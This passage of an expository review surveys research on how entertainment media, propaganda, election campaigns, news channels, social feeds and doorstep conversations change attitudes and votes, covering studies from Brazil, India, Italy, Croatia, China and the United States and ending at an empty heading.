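The results on age and plot are the most convincing, because the heroines' ages and fortunes went up and down from year to year while the birth rate steadily fell. They suggest identification, in which viewers see something of themselves in a character and treat that character as a model. The SBT comparison is weaker because SBT began only in 1980 and had a smaller audience, which could have made a real effect harder to detect.

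The census recorded births but did not ask about opinions. A mother who stopped at three may have come to care less about having a large family, or she may always have wanted a small one and now thought it respectable. In a focus group that La Ferrara and colleagues describe, Brazilian women used pictures to portray families on television as small, rich and happy, and ordinary families as larger, poor and unhappy. If viewers took that contrast as information about what children cost, they could have changed their plans without changing their values.

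### Cable television in Indian villages

*The Power of TV* (Jensen and Oster, 2009) uses a survey that followed Indian households from 2001 to 2003 and asked women directly about their attitudes. Of the 180 communities surveyed, almost all of them villages, 21 got cable television during those years. Compared with women elsewhere, women in these communities became less accepting of domestic violence and less likely to prefer sons. They also reported more say in household decisions and more freedom to go out.

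Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, reanalysed the data and reproduced most of these results. They then looked separately at the six situations in which women had said whether it was acceptable for a husband to beat his wife. The table shows their estimates of how much cable's arrival changed acceptance of beating in each situation, with 95% ranges calculated from their standard errors.

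| A husband may beat his wife if | Change (percentage points) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| He suspects her of being unfaithful | +1.3 | −1.8 to 4.4 |
| She misuses household money | −5.4 | −9.3 to −1.5 |
| She shows disrespect | −2.8 | −7.3 to 1.7 |
| She leaves home without telling him | +1.6 | −1.1 to 4.3 |
| She neglects the children | −3.6 | −7.1 to −0.1 |
| She cooks badly | −7.1 | −13.2 to −1.0 |

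Together, these changes mean that the average woman accepted beating in 0.16 fewer of the six situations, which is equivalent to about one woman in six accepting it in one fewer situation.

The question about money caused much of the dispute. Jensen and Oster had described it as asking about a wife whose parents failed to provide expected jewellery or money. The interviewers had instead asked about a wife who misused household money, because a suspected dowry murder was in the news. Without this question, the overall effect falls from 0.16 to 0.11 situations and is no longer clearly different from zero.

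In the World Bank's *How scientific are scientific replications?*, Berk Özler, an economist at the bank, strongly criticized an earlier version of the replication. He called some of its analysis data mining, because the replicators had removed the item with one of the strongest effects and then tested dozens of subgroups without correcting for the number of tests. Jensen and Oster replied that only one of 18 reasonable ways to construct the measure made the result statistically insignificant. 3ie, which funded the replication, answered on the World Bank blog that it did not see the replication as proving or disproving the original study.

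Özler is right that Jensen and Oster misdescribed the money question, but it was still about whether a husband may beat his wife. Removing it was bound to shrink the average, because answers to it had changed a lot. The drop from 0.16 to 0.11 is also well within the uncertainty of either estimate.

Two of the replicators' other findings are harder to dismiss. The first is that cable had almost no effect on women with no education, who were 54% of the sample. Among the other women, the number of situations in which they accepted wife-beating fell by 0.32. This result does not depend on the dozens of subgroup tests that Özler criticized, and Jensen and Oster had themselves reported larger effects among better-educated women in a working paper. Uneducated women watched less television, but that explains only part of the gap. By the replicators' figures, about 57% of them in villages with cable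 watched every week, compared with 84% of the others.

In Brazil the effect was strongest among the less educated. Novelas had familiar settings and everyday language, which may have helped poor viewers identify with the characters. The Indian survey did not record which programmes women watched, so it cannot show whether this explains the difference.

The other finding is that the share of women who rejected beating in every situation did not change, give or take about 4 points. A woman who stops accepting violence over a badly cooked meal but still accepts it over suspected infidelity has changed her mind about what a husband may reasonably punish, without adopting a general principle that husbands should not hit their wives. So the evidence that attitudes changed is fairly good, but there is little sign that cable changed the value behind them.

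The study has other limits. Only 21 villages got cable, so an estimate could easily be too large by chance. The results on school enrolment mostly disappeared when the replicators corrected the data and allowed for school quality. Women's answers changed within about a year of cable arriving, but the survey ended in 2003, so it cannot show whether the new attitudes lasted. Some women may simply have learned from television what an interviewer from the city would want to hear.

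### Confronting viewers with their own values

These programmes changed values at most as a side effect. *The great American values test* (Ball-Rokeach, Rokeach and Grube, 1984) reports a test of a television programme designed to change values directly, by showing viewers inconsistencies among their own values.

Suppose a viewer ranks freedom near the top of a list of values and equality near the bottom, and a presenter points out that people with this ranking seem to want freedom mainly for themselves. A viewer who likes to think of himself as fair will find that uncomfortable, and can remove the discomfort by moving equality up the list. He has less reason to resist than if someone told him his values were wrong, because he is being asked to live up to a standard he already holds. However, he could also become consistent by caring less about freedom, or decide that the ranking exercise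 was silly.

The researchers used a second city for comparison and measured donations as well as answers to questions. Donations are a useful check because viewers can easily work out which answer fits a programme's message, but giving money costs them something. Donations are not conclusive, though, because the extra support could come mostly from people who already believed in the cause, as it could in the AI petition experiment.

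Viewers also chose whether to watch. People who watch a programme about their own values are probably more interested in the subject than those who don't, and may be more willing to reconsider or donate. Comparing everyone in the two cities would avoid this problem, but a local event in either city could then produce a difference by itself. A stronger test would assign the programme at random across many cities and ask people to rank their values again years later.

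### Berlusconi's channels

Italian researchers have followed the effects of entertainment for much longer. In the early 1980s the businessman Silvio Berlusconi built Mediaset, a network of commercial channels that showed soap operas, cartoons, sport and quiz shows, while public television gave most of its time to news and educational programmes. Mediaset had no news programmes until 1991, and Berlusconi reportedly had no plans to enter politics until 1992 or 1993.

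*The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) compared places that could receive Mediaset early with places that got it later. The signal reached about half the population in 1985 and 98% by the end of 1990. The researchers used differences in reception caused by hills and other obstacles, much as Yanagizawa-Drott did in Rwanda. Mediaset had taken over most of its early transmitters from local stations, so Berlusconi is unlikely to have chosen their locations with elections in mind.

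In a 2017 version of the study, Durante and colleagues found that when Berlusconi first ran for office in 1994, his party won about 1 percentage point more in places that had early access to Mediaset, his television network. The advantage lasted for five elections, until 2008, although by then nearly everyone had been able to watch Mediaset for almost two decades. In 2013 it disappeared, but the same places gave more votes to the Five Star Movement, a new anti-establishment party led by a former comedian. The researchers conclude that early viewers had become more open to populist politicians in general, rather than loyal to Berlusconi.

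The effect was close to 10 points among people who first received Mediaset before age 10 or at 55 and over, the age groups that watched the most television. These groups made up well over a tenth of voters, so the figure looks high beside an average effect of 1 point and is probably best treated as a rough estimate.

Durante and colleagues give a different explanation for each age group. Older viewers grew attached to Mediaset and kept watching when it introduced news programmes that strongly favoured Berlusconi. For them, entertainment mainly built an audience for later political persuasion. People who had watched as children scored lower on numeracy and literacy tests as adults, were less interested in politics and were less likely to take part in voluntary associations. Berlusconi's party was popular with less educated and less engaged voters, and he used simpler language than other politicians.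 Much the same was true of the Five Star Movement and its leader.

If this is right, the programmes did not need to contain any political message. A boy who spent his afternoons watching cartoons may have read less and joined fewer clubs, and so become a voter who preferred a plain-speaking outsider. Angelucci and De Sio (2023), in *The Cultural (Even More Than Political) Legacy of Entertainment TV*, argue instead that Mediaset left a cultural legacy through the values and worldviews its programmes presented. Civic engagement is closer to a value than a vote is, so its decline fits either account.

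The 1-point advantage held steady over five elections, but it may have come mainly from older viewers at first and increasingly from younger ones later. Someone who was 55 in 1985 was 78 by 2008, and many of the children were too young to vote in 1994. The older viewers also kept hearing pro-Berlusconi news after 1991, so their votes do not show how long the effect of entertainment alone would have lasted.

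### "The Birth of a Nation"

The longest-lasting effect that researchers have attributed to a single piece of entertainment comes from *The Birth of a Nation*, a 1915 silent film and the first American blockbuster. It told a fictional story of how the Ku Klux Klan began, using racist stereotypes of Black Americans. The film toured the country as a road show for five years, reaching different counties at different times.

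Ang (2023) found that lynchings and race riots rose sharply when *The Birth of a Nation* arrived in a county. The timing suggests that long-standing racism doesn't explain the rise, because a county that had always been unusually racist should have been violent before the film came too. The timing is less helpful for ruling out that organizers tended to bring the film to counties when racial tension was already rising.

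The Klan grew over several years, so Ang needed another method to estimate the film's effect on it. A road show needed a suitable theatre, and counties that already had one before 1915 were more likely to get the film. The film's later success could not have caused those theatres to be built. Using only the differences in screenings that these older theatres predict, Ang found that the film significantly increased local support for the Klan in the 1920s. The method assumes that the theatres had no other connection with the Klan. That is debatable unless the analysis fully adjusts for other differences between towns, since those with theatres may also have had more clubs and meeting halls.

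Robert Kaestner, another economist, re-examined the results on violence, the Klan and modern hate groups in *A Critique of "The Birth of a Nation"* (2023). He describes the measure of Klan support as whether a county ever had a chapter by 1930. A chapter with thirty members counts the same as one with three thousand. The measure can show that the film helped the Klan establish itself in more places, but it is weak evidence of how many people joined or changed their opinion of Black Americans.

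The violence could also have risen through coordination, as in Rwanda, if viewers saw packed theatres cheering the Klan and realised how many neighbours shared their hostility. Researchers cannot distinguish this from persuasion using counts of lynchings. According to a summary by Harvard Kennedy School, Ang's study also found a wave of Klan recruitment where the film was shown, so men emboldened by the screenings may soon have had an organisation to join.

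A century later, the counties that the road show visited still had more hate groups and hate crimes than other counties. Almost nobody who saw the film was still alive, so if it caused the difference, its influence must have been passed down to people who never saw it.

Parents may have passed admiration for the Klan down to their children and grandchildren, and the same process may help explain why antisemitism persisted in some German towns. But people also move and marry outsiders, which should weaken a family tradition over four generations.

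Organizations can survive that kind of turnover. A Klan chapter could recruit newcomers, hold meetings, help members in business and local politics, and replace its leaders when they died. After it closed, former members would still know one another and could start a similar group. This explanation also fits the modern outcome, because a county can have a hate group with a few dozen members even if its average resident is no more racist than people elsewhere.

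Violence might have had lasting effects of its own. If lynchings drove Black families out of a county, white children there would have grown up with fewer Black neighbours, whatever their parents or the Klan taught them.

Organizations seem the most likely of these routes, because the evidence links the film more directly to Klan chapters than to anyone's beliefs. But the link with hate groups today is an association across a hundred years in which much else happened. Counties where the film was shown but no Klan chapter ever formed could help test this explanation. If they also have more hate groups today, families or the effects of the violence probably matter more than the organization did.

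## Election campaigns, news channels and doorstep conversations

Most adults in a democracy hear rival messages. A voter who sees an advertisement for one candidate will probably see one for the other, and also hears political opinions from a party, a newspaper and relatives. American election campaigns are well suited to measuring persuasion under these conditions because researchers can randomly choose which voters a campaign contacts.

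### Contact in the last weeks of a campaign

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new studies. They tested letters, phone calls, door-to-door visits and advertisements from real campaigns. Kalla and Broockman's best guess from the earlier experiments is that contact in the last two months before a general election wins over about one voter in 800. The most optimistic reading is one in 175.

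In the new studies, canvassers from a partner organization went door to door, asking voters which issue mattered most to them and then explaining the candidates' records on it. The comparison group also had a doorstep conversation, but without the political argument. Everyone in both groups had therefore opened the door, so unread leaflets can't explain the results. In the experiments that measured opinion during the last two months of the 2016 campaign, the average effect was −0.005 SD, with a 95% range of about −0.04 to 0.03.

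The canvassers could persuade voters in other kinds of elections. In Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor, the same organization raised support for its candidate by about 11 percentage points. All the candidates in a primary belong to one party, so voters cannot rely on the party label. Campaigns also had clear effects on ballot measures, which have no party label. Kalla and Broockman argue that by the end of a general election most voters have absorbed all the information they want and rely on party to decide how to vote.

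There were a few exceptions even then. In Oregon in 2008, a group used a survey to find voters who supported abortion rights, then wrote to tell them that their Republican senator did not consistently support those rights. The letters raised the vote against the senator by about 4 points. In North Carolina in 2016, canvassers left leaflets attacking the governor over a law on which bathrooms transgender people could use. Black voters seemed to respond well and white voters badly, so the organization removed many white voters from its list. According to the Scholars Strategy Network (2017), in one state, using early experiments to choose whom to visit gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than the usual methods did. Kalla and Broockman warn that some of these exceptions could be flukes, and the evidence on improved targeting comes from comparisons that were not fully randomized.

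### Does a better advertisement help?

Some advertisements could be very effective even if the average effect is near zero. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) looked for such advertisements by testing 49 from the 2016 presidential campaign on 34,000 people in 59 experiments. Participants watched one or two campaign advertisements, or one for car insurance, and answered a short survey straight afterwards.

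The average advertisement changed a candidate's rating by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Its effect on voting intention was 0.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Attack ads worked about as well as positive ones, and Democrats, Republicans and independents responded similarly.

Coppock and colleagues estimate that the advertisements' true effects on ratings varied a little, with a standard deviation of 0.07 points. An advertisement two standard deviations better than average, roughly the best in forty, would therefore move ratings by about 0.19 points. Choosing the best advertisements could multiply the effect several times, but it would still be small. These were short films about two of the most famous people in the country, and an unfamiliar subject might leave more room for improvement.

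### How quickly the effects fade

In January 2006 the Texas governor, Rick Perry, let researchers randomize the start dates and volume of his television advertisements in 18 media markets. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011), in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, tracked opinion with daily telephone polls. According to J-PAL's *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, Perry's standing was 4.73 points higher in weeks when the advertisements ran and 0.17 points lower in the week after, so the gain did not last. At the heaviest volume, the campaign paid less than $5 for each voter it temporarily moved.

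Kalla and Broockman found the same pattern in other campaigns. The table shows effects in percentage points.

| Campaign | Early contact, measured at once | Same voters, measured later | Same tactic, used near election day |
|---|---|---|---|
| State legislature, letters | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Ohio Senate seat, doorstep visits | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Washington state legislature, doorstep visits | 5.8 | 1.9 | Not tested |

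Only the figures in the first column differ clearly from zero.

In *How Quickly We Forget*, Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013) extended the Texas result by matching records of advertising to surveys and votes across the country. An advertisement lost half its effect in about four days in the 2000 presidential election, and in one or two days in the 2006 races for Congress and governor. The exact rate depends heavily on the type of curve they fitted, and the advertising was not randomized, but the effect decayed in every version.

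The researchers suggest that people form opinions in two ways. Most voters answer a pollster with whatever comes to mind, so an advertisement affects their answer only while they remember it. A few think about a message when they hear it, adjust their overall opinion and keep the new opinion after forgetting the message. This could explain why some of the effect in the presidential race lasted at least six weeks.

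Constant repetition can sustain a short-lived effect, but the effect does not grow without limit. If each day's advertising has the same immediate effect and half of that effect disappears every four days, the total levels off at about six times the effect of one day. Any part of the effect that fades more slowly could still build up.

Policy opinions can last longer than opinions of candidates, though not always. *“Outside Lobbying” over the Airwaves* (2021) randomized 31,404 voters to three weeks of television advertisements about immigration or transgender rights. Three of the four advertisements did little, and the effect of the fourth faded within a day, although voters remembered a fact from one of them. *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) found that reading a single opinion article moved people by about half a point on a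 seven-point scale, and that an effect remained a month later. The articles barely changed opinions on other issues, which suggests that they changed attitudes rather than values.

Repeating a message seems to delay the decay of its effect more than prevent it. In *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion*, 83% of the effect of three messages about climate change remained after a week, compared with 32% for one message. After eight weeks there was no difference, and only 6–8% of participants were still persuaded. Three messages also persuaded no more people than one did.

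Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) tried to measure in *Dynamic Persuasion* whether the effects of partisan news build up. A Fox News article against legalizing marijuana shifted readers' views by about 0.13 standard deviations, a borderline significant effect, and the estimate was nearly the same a week later. The researchers concluded that measuring how much a second article adds to the first would take an impractically large experiment. Trials alone are therefore unlikely to show what thirty years of messages would do.

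### Years of Fox News

Natural experiments give some evidence on longer exposure. DellaVigna and Kaplan's *The Fox News Effect* (2007), the cable study mentioned earlier, found that Republicans gained an extra 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points of the presidential vote in towns that had the channel by 2000. As Hill and colleagues point out, the study could not show how long the gain would have lasted if Fox had stopped broadcasting.

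Martin and Yurukoglu's *Bias in Cable News* (2017) estimated Fox News's effect on voting using its channel number on local cable menus. People watch a channel slightly more when its number is low, and cable companies did not seem to assign the numbers according to local politics. Among viewers who watched more because of a lower number, an extra 2.5 minutes of Fox a week raised the Republican vote by 0.3 points. Martin and Yurukoglu then modeled how people choose their news and how the news changes them. Their model implies that without Fox the Republican share would have been about half a point lower in 2000 and 6 points lower in 2008.

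The 2008 figure is far larger than any effect in the campaign experiments, but it depends on the model's assumptions as well as the channel numbers. The two kinds of evidence may also be compatible. A canvasser gets a few minutes with a voter who knows why they came, while a regular viewer chooses to watch Fox for years and hears which stories matter as well as what to think of them.

In September 2020, Broockman and Kalla offered 304 of the 763 regular Fox viewers they had recruited $15 an hour to watch CNN instead (*Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, 2025). The viewers reported watching about 14 hours of Fox a week, and 92% called themselves Republicans, according to CJR's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022). Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel* reports that the paid group watched an average of 5.8 hours of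 CNN a week.

After a month, the paid viewers were about 5 points more likely than the others to believe that people suffer from long Covid, and about 7 points more likely to support voting by post. Interviewed for Picot's *Priority Theme Spotlight*, the two researchers attribute part of the effect to "partisan coverage filtering", in which a channel leaves out news that hurts its own side. Some viewers had therefore learned facts that Fox had left out. The changes seem to have largely faded after the payments stopped, when most participants went back to Fox.

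### Social media feeds

Around the 2020 election, academics working with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, changed what consenting users saw for three months. One team replaced the usual feed, which ranks posts by predicted interest to the user, with one that showed the newest posts first. Another removed reshared posts. A third team cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about one-third for some of its more than 23,000 participants. Users saw quite different posts, but the researchers found no clear effect on political polarization.

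These results are weaker evidence about deliberate persuasion than they may seem. Nobody was choosing posts to move users towards a particular view, and users still had their other sources of news. Meta also introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the feed used for comparison differed somewhat from the usual one.

Later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move posts expressing hostility to the other party up or down users' feeds for ten days. This changed how warmly users felt towards that party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

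Gauthier and colleagues, in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), assigned users to X's algorithm or to a newest-first feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithm became more conservative on several current issues, including the war in Ukraine, but did not change their party. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable opposite effect. The researchers found that the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists and that users kept following them after it was switched off, which is a likely reason for the difference. A brief influence may therefore last longer if it changes what people see afterwards.

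### Ten minutes on the doorstep

The best-known exception to rapid decay comes from conversations about prejudice. In 2015 *Science* retracted a study of doorstep conversations about same-sex marriage after Broockman, Kalla and a colleague found irregularities in its data. Broockman and Kalla then ran a real test of the method in Miami and reported it in *Durably Reducing Transphobia* (2016).

Canvassers visited voters to talk about a local law protecting transgender people from discrimination. They asked for each voter's opinion and listened without criticizing it. Then they asked about a time when someone had judged the voter for being different, and encouraged the voter to see a connection with what transgender people go through. A man might remember how colleagues treated him after an injury and conclude he would not want anyone else to feel that way. Voters in the comparison group talked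 about recycling.

The researchers compared 501 people who came to the door. A conversation of about ten minutes made voters feel warmer towards transgender people by roughly 10 points on a 100-point scale, and the effect was still there three months later. The change was slightly larger than the improvement in Americans' feelings towards gay people between 1998 and 2012. Support for the law also rose, and it stayed higher after the researchers showed voters an opposing advertisement. Canvassers who were not transgender also changed people's minds.

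Effects in later experiments were much smaller. In 2020 Kalla and Broockman published three more experiments, with 6,869 voters in seven places, on attitudes to transgender people and unauthorized immigrants. In the experiment on immigration, arguments alone had no effect. Conversations that also included a non-judgmental exchange of personal stories moved attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations (SD) for at least four months. Where opinion is evenly split, that equals about 3 percentage points. The effects in the other two experiments were 0.08 and 0.04 SD.

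Researchers have moved away from their first explanation of why the method works. The Miami study emphasized the voter's memory of being judged. In 2023, Kalla and Broockman compared different kinds of story and found the best evidence that hearing about the experiences of someone from the other group changes attitudes. The voter's own memory seemed to add less. Listening without judgment may matter mainly because it keeps people from defending their position, but the experiments do not fully isolate that effect.

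These conversations changed attitudes towards a group without necessarily changing a value. A voter who already thinks it is wrong to judge people for being different only has to apply that standard to someone new. The television programme that showed viewers inconsistencies among their own values worked in a similar way. This reliance on existing values may be why the conversations had lasting effects, but it also limits how well the method could persuade people to give up a standard they already hold.

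A doorstep conversation takes a trained volunteer several minutes, and most people don't come to the door. A chatbot can hold conversations without using volunteers' time. Chen and colleagues based their chatbot's instructions partly on the canvassers' training materials, and found it about as persuasive as campaign advertisements once people were exposed to it.

### When rival messages cancel out

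Election campaigns can sway voters yet appear to have little effect because rival campaigns cancel each other out. Suppose one candidate's advertising wins over 3 voters in every 100, and the rival's wins over 3 in every 100 the other way. The polls will not change, but if either campaign stopped, its candidate would lose 3 points. *How Campaign Ads Stimulate Political Interest* makes this point about older campaign studies, which could not separate the two sides' effects because rivals tend to spend heavily in the same places.

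Kalla and Broockman argue that cancellation of this kind cannot explain their results, because they randomized individual voters and the opposing campaign did not know whom to send extra replies to. They are right about extra replies, but everyone in their experiments, contacted or not, was living through a campaign in which both sides were already advertising. An extra message may have no effect because voters have already heard the reply to it. Kalla and Broockman's explanation relies partly on such competing messages, and the stronger effects early in a campaign fit that explanation.

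Hill and colleagues estimated that if a candidate shows voters two advertisements a day for six weeks and the opponent shows one, the candidate gains about 2.9 points in a presidential election and 2.6 points in other races, with a wide margin of error for both. About half of the presidential gain comes from the last week.

The advantage does not last if the other side catches up. Meg Whitman spent $140 million on her 2010 campaign for governor of California, while her opponent, Jerry Brown, spent $25 million. Whitman led until mid-September, while most of the advertising was hers. Then Brown began to spend, and Whitman lost by a clear margin.

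A one-sided campaign that never ended would be a different test. Kalla and Broockman suggest randomizing a party's entire strategy across districts, which would measure the combined effect of many contacts that are too weak to detect individually. That experiment would not test a one-sided campaign, though, because the other party could still respond.

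## Language bans and foreign broadcasts that backfired

Most campaign messages move people slightly in the intended direction or not at all. Some governments and broadcasters have moved their audience further from the position they promoted, as Nazi radio may have done in some German cities. The best-documented case is a pair of American laws meant to make the children of German immigrants more American.

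### Two states that banned German

In 1900 German immigrants and their children made up more than a tenth of the US population. Many church schools taught partly in German, and Cincinnati and Indianapolis ran bilingual public schools. Other Americans generally saw German immigrants as loyal and quick to fit in. That changed when the United States entered the First World War in 1917. Mobs attacked German Americans, and 23 states restricted foreign languages in elementary schools between 1917 and 1923. Indiana and Ohio singled out German in 1919, and their bans covered private schools too. The Supreme Court ended such bans in private schools in 1923.

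*Backlash* (Fouka, 2016) compared Indiana and Ohio with neighbouring Michigan and Kentucky, which had no language laws. The study began with 30,987 American-born men and boys who had German-born parents and lived near these state borders in 1920. Fouka traced about 14,600 of them to the 1930 or 1940 census and used army records to see who volunteered in the Second World War.

An Ohio boy born in 1910 was at school during the ban, while a man born in 1895 had already left. Fouka compared these two age groups and subtracted the ordinary difference between them, measured in the states without a ban, much as Cantoni and colleagues did with Chinese provinces. This removes the effect of any wartime hostility that was equally strong in all four states. The results would be misleading if something else had affected only the younger men in Indiana and Ohio. There is little sign of that, since older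 men's choices in the states with and without a ban had not been diverging before it. The effect on names was also largest for those born between 1907 and 1912, who were most exposed to the ban.

The younger men in Indiana and Ohio who had two German parents became more German on all three of Fouka's measures, although the ban was meant to make them more American.

| Outcome for men at school during the ban | Both parents German | Only the father German |
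|---|---|---|
| Names they gave their children | Clearly more German | Slightly less German, possibly by chance |
| Marrying within the German group | 7–9 points more likely | More likely, but by less |
| Volunteering for the army by 1942 | 7–9 points less likely | Up to 9.5 points less likely |

The change in names was about as large as a father choosing Adelbert instead of Ted. The fall in volunteering is striking because only 13% of the younger men volunteered on average, and because volunteering meant fighting their parents' country. Fouka found no similar fall among men with Italian parents.

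The marriage result is the weakest. It appears only after adjusting for the number of possible German partners, and the men were still under 28 when the 1930 census recorded their wives. All three results also rest on four states. Fouka treats each year group in each state as a separate case, but the bans were adopted by whole states. Two bans could be distributed among four states in only six ways, so a test that compared whole states could not put the probability of a chance result below one in six.

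But a broader study by Adriana Lleras-Muney and Allison Shertzer found that English-only school laws made very little difference, on average, to immigrant children's fluency, schooling or army service, according to a summary by SIOE, a society of economists. The study covered many immigrant groups, few of which had as many schools of their own to lose as the Germans did.

The ban did succeed in reducing the teaching of German. Most church schools did not bring German back after 1923, and the number of high school students learning it never recovered.

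### How parents made up for the schools

Fouka explains the backlash with a model in which parents' efforts at home can substitute for schooling. For example, a couple in Indiana who want their son to grow up German can leave much of the work to his teacher while his school teaches in German. After the ban, they speak more German at home, send him to a German Sunday school and tell him more about Germany. A couple who care less about being German don't make up for the lost schooling, and their son becomes more American.

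The differences between families mostly fit this account. Names became more German only when both parents were German, and these couples probably cared more about their culture than Germans who had married outsiders. The effect on names was also larger in counties with more Lutherans, whose churches were especially committed to teaching in German. It was larger where Germans were a smaller share of the population. Parents in a mostly English-speaking town had to teach their children the culture themselves, while a boy in a heavily German district would pick it up from neighbours and friends.

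Some direct evidence also comes from slides for a later talk, *Language policies in education and the possibility of identity backlash* (Fouka, 2023). Fouka compares Sunday school enrolment and German-language church services in places with and without a ban, and presents the differences as evidence that families found substitutes for school.

But substitution alone should not produce a backlash. Parents who were content with how German their son was before the ban would only try to restore that level. Fouka's model therefore needs a second step, in which children influence one another. Each family's extra effort then also affects other families' children, so the children can end up more German than before the ban.

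Resentment is another possible explanation. A boy who learned at eight that his state considered his parents' language unfit for school might resent the country for years, whatever his parents did at home. That would fit the results for men with only one German parent, who were just as reluctant to volunteer but did not give their children more German names. Worse education does not seem to explain the ban's effects, since the boys affected stayed in school slightly longer, if anything.

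Other school policies have had mixed results. France used its schools to turn a country of many regional languages into a mostly French-speaking one. Prussia tried to use its schools to make its Polish minority more German. *Bilingual Education and Identity* (Caminal, Di Paolo and Ferrer-i-Carbonell, 2025) cites research finding that higher central spending on education in Prussia raised support for nationalist parties overall but strengthened Polish identity among the Poles.

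Caminal and colleagues studied Catalonia, where schools switched after 1983 from teaching only in Spanish to teaching mainly in Catalan. An earlier study had concluded that this made pupils feel more Catalan, but that result disappears with a small change in how the study adjusts for age. In newer surveys, ten years of the new schooling lowered the share of people who felt "only Catalan" by about 5 points, from 38%. The whole decline came from people with non-Catalan backgrounds. Caminal and colleagues say the reform might have caused a backlash. If it did, a policy can provoke a backlash without being harsh, since the Catalan parliament had passed the language law unanimously and pupils still learned Spanish.

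### Serbian radio in Croatian villages

Croatia and Serbia fought a war from 1991 to 1995, and Serbian forces occupied much of the Croatian border region. More than a decade later, Serbia's public radio stations still had an official mission to strengthen Serbian national identity. Their signal reached some Croatian villages, where people could easily understand the language. *Cross-Border Media and Nationalism* (DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2014) studied how these unintended listeners reacted.

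The researchers visited 139 villages with an ordinary portable radio and picked up Serbian public stations in 16 of them. In a small street survey, about three quarters of people in villages with reception said they listened to Serbian radio at least sometimes, compared with 38% elsewhere. Music seems to have been a large part of why people listened. Some popular singers from the Yugoslav years were hard to hear in Croatia for political reasons, and people who tuned in for them also heard the news.

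Extreme nationalist Croatian parties averaged 7% of the vote in the 2007 election, and their share was about 2.6 percentage points higher in villages with reception than in those without. The more moderate nationalist party lost votes. Villages with reception were also 35 to 40 points more likely to have anti-Serb graffiti in the centre, such as "Kill a Serb". The broadcasts converted an estimated 3% to 4% of listeners who would otherwise have voted differently. This is low compared with the rates at which media persuade their intended audiences.

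Sixteen villages is a small sample, but the researchers found similar results when they calculated signal strength for 417 villages. Hungarian radio, which few Croats understand, had no effect on the vote, so good reception in general does not explain the result. The pattern appeared again in the 2011 election but hardly at all in 2003. DellaVigna and colleagues point out that in 2003 engineers were still repairing transmitters and many refugees had not come home.

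A laboratory experiment helps show what listeners were reacting to. DellaVigna and colleagues randomly divided 80 Croatian students into three groups. One group heard only Croatian news and songs. The second also heard material from Serbian public radio, and the third also heard material from B92, an independent Serbian station that was more neutral toward Croats. Both kinds of Serbian material made students more hostile to Serbs, and the public radio had the larger effect. Neither changed their views of Bosnians or Hungarians.

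None of the news items mentioned the war, but one of the public station's songs was about a Serbian paramilitary commander accused of war crimes in Croatia. So the students were probably reacting to a sign of hostility rather than to an argument they found unconvincing. With so few students, the size of the difference between the two stations is uncertain. The experiment also measured attitudes immediately after the broadcasts, so it cannot show that years of listening have the same effect.

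### Crude propaganda in China

The Chinese government broadcasts some propaganda that hardly anyone finds persuasive. In *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda*, Huang (2018) tested three real examples on 598 Chinese internet users in 2016. One group saw a gushing poem about the country's leader, Xi Jinping, with a photograph of a slogan promising absolute loyalty. Another saw an editorial attacking a businessman who had criticized Xi. A third saw a news report that 95% of overseas viewers had liked a widely mocked New Year television show. A fourth group saw no propaganda.

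People who saw one of the messages rated the country and its government less favourably, by about 0.04 on average across five questions, each scored from 0 to 1. But they were also less willing to join a protest, by about 0.07 on a similar scale. Huang's explanation is that a government able to make a whole nation sit through absurd messages must be powerful, and therefore dangerous to challenge.

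People who think less of a government therefore do not necessarily defy it, and may obey slogans they despise. Huang and Cruz (2022), in *Propaganda, Presumed Influence, and Collective Protest*, suggest that propaganda can restrain dissent more effectively through people's beliefs about others than by influencing them directly. A critic who suspects that the neighbours believe the slogans, or are too afraid to resist, will expect few people to join a protest.

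Later evidence supports only part of this. Yang and Zhu (2025), in *Twisted tongue*, surveyed 3,314 people in China in December 2022, just after the government abruptly abandoned its strict Covid restrictions. A crude message in favour of reopening did not clearly lower people's opinion of the government's record or their willingness to protest against a local lockdown. It did make them more likely to think such a protest would be legitimate, since the central government now seemed to be on the protesters' side. Willingness to protest fell only among people who saw two contradictory crude messages, the first demanding lockdowns and the second demanding reopening.

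People who saw only messages for reopening moved towards the government's new position, whether the wording was crude or reasoned. Yang and Zhu note that some may have favoured reopening all along and now felt free to say so. *Political context and citizen information* (2019), another experiment in China, found that propaganda had no effect on average internet users but persuaded well-informed ones when events confirmed it. So crude propaganda can damage a government's reputation, but does not do so reliably.

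### Arguments seldom backfire

The idea that people hold their beliefs more firmly when told facts that contradict them became popular after a 2010 study by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler. In the study, conservatives who were told that American forces had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq became more convinced that the weapons had been found.

Other researchers have struggled to replicate the effect. In experiments on politically divisive facts, Wood and Porter (2018), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, found that people generally accepted corrections, even those awkward for their own side. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, found no backlash in three large survey experiments, under conditions that should have favoured it. On average, people moved in the direction of the information they saw. Coppock (2016)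 drew on 20 survey experiments in the dissertation *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable* and found that people usually make a small, lasting shift towards the message, and that the shift is similar across different kinds of people.

These experiments cannot rule out that some people moved away from the message, because an average can hide opposing changes. But if backlash were common among committed conservatives, for example, it should show up in that group's average, and it rarely does.

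### Threats and compulsion

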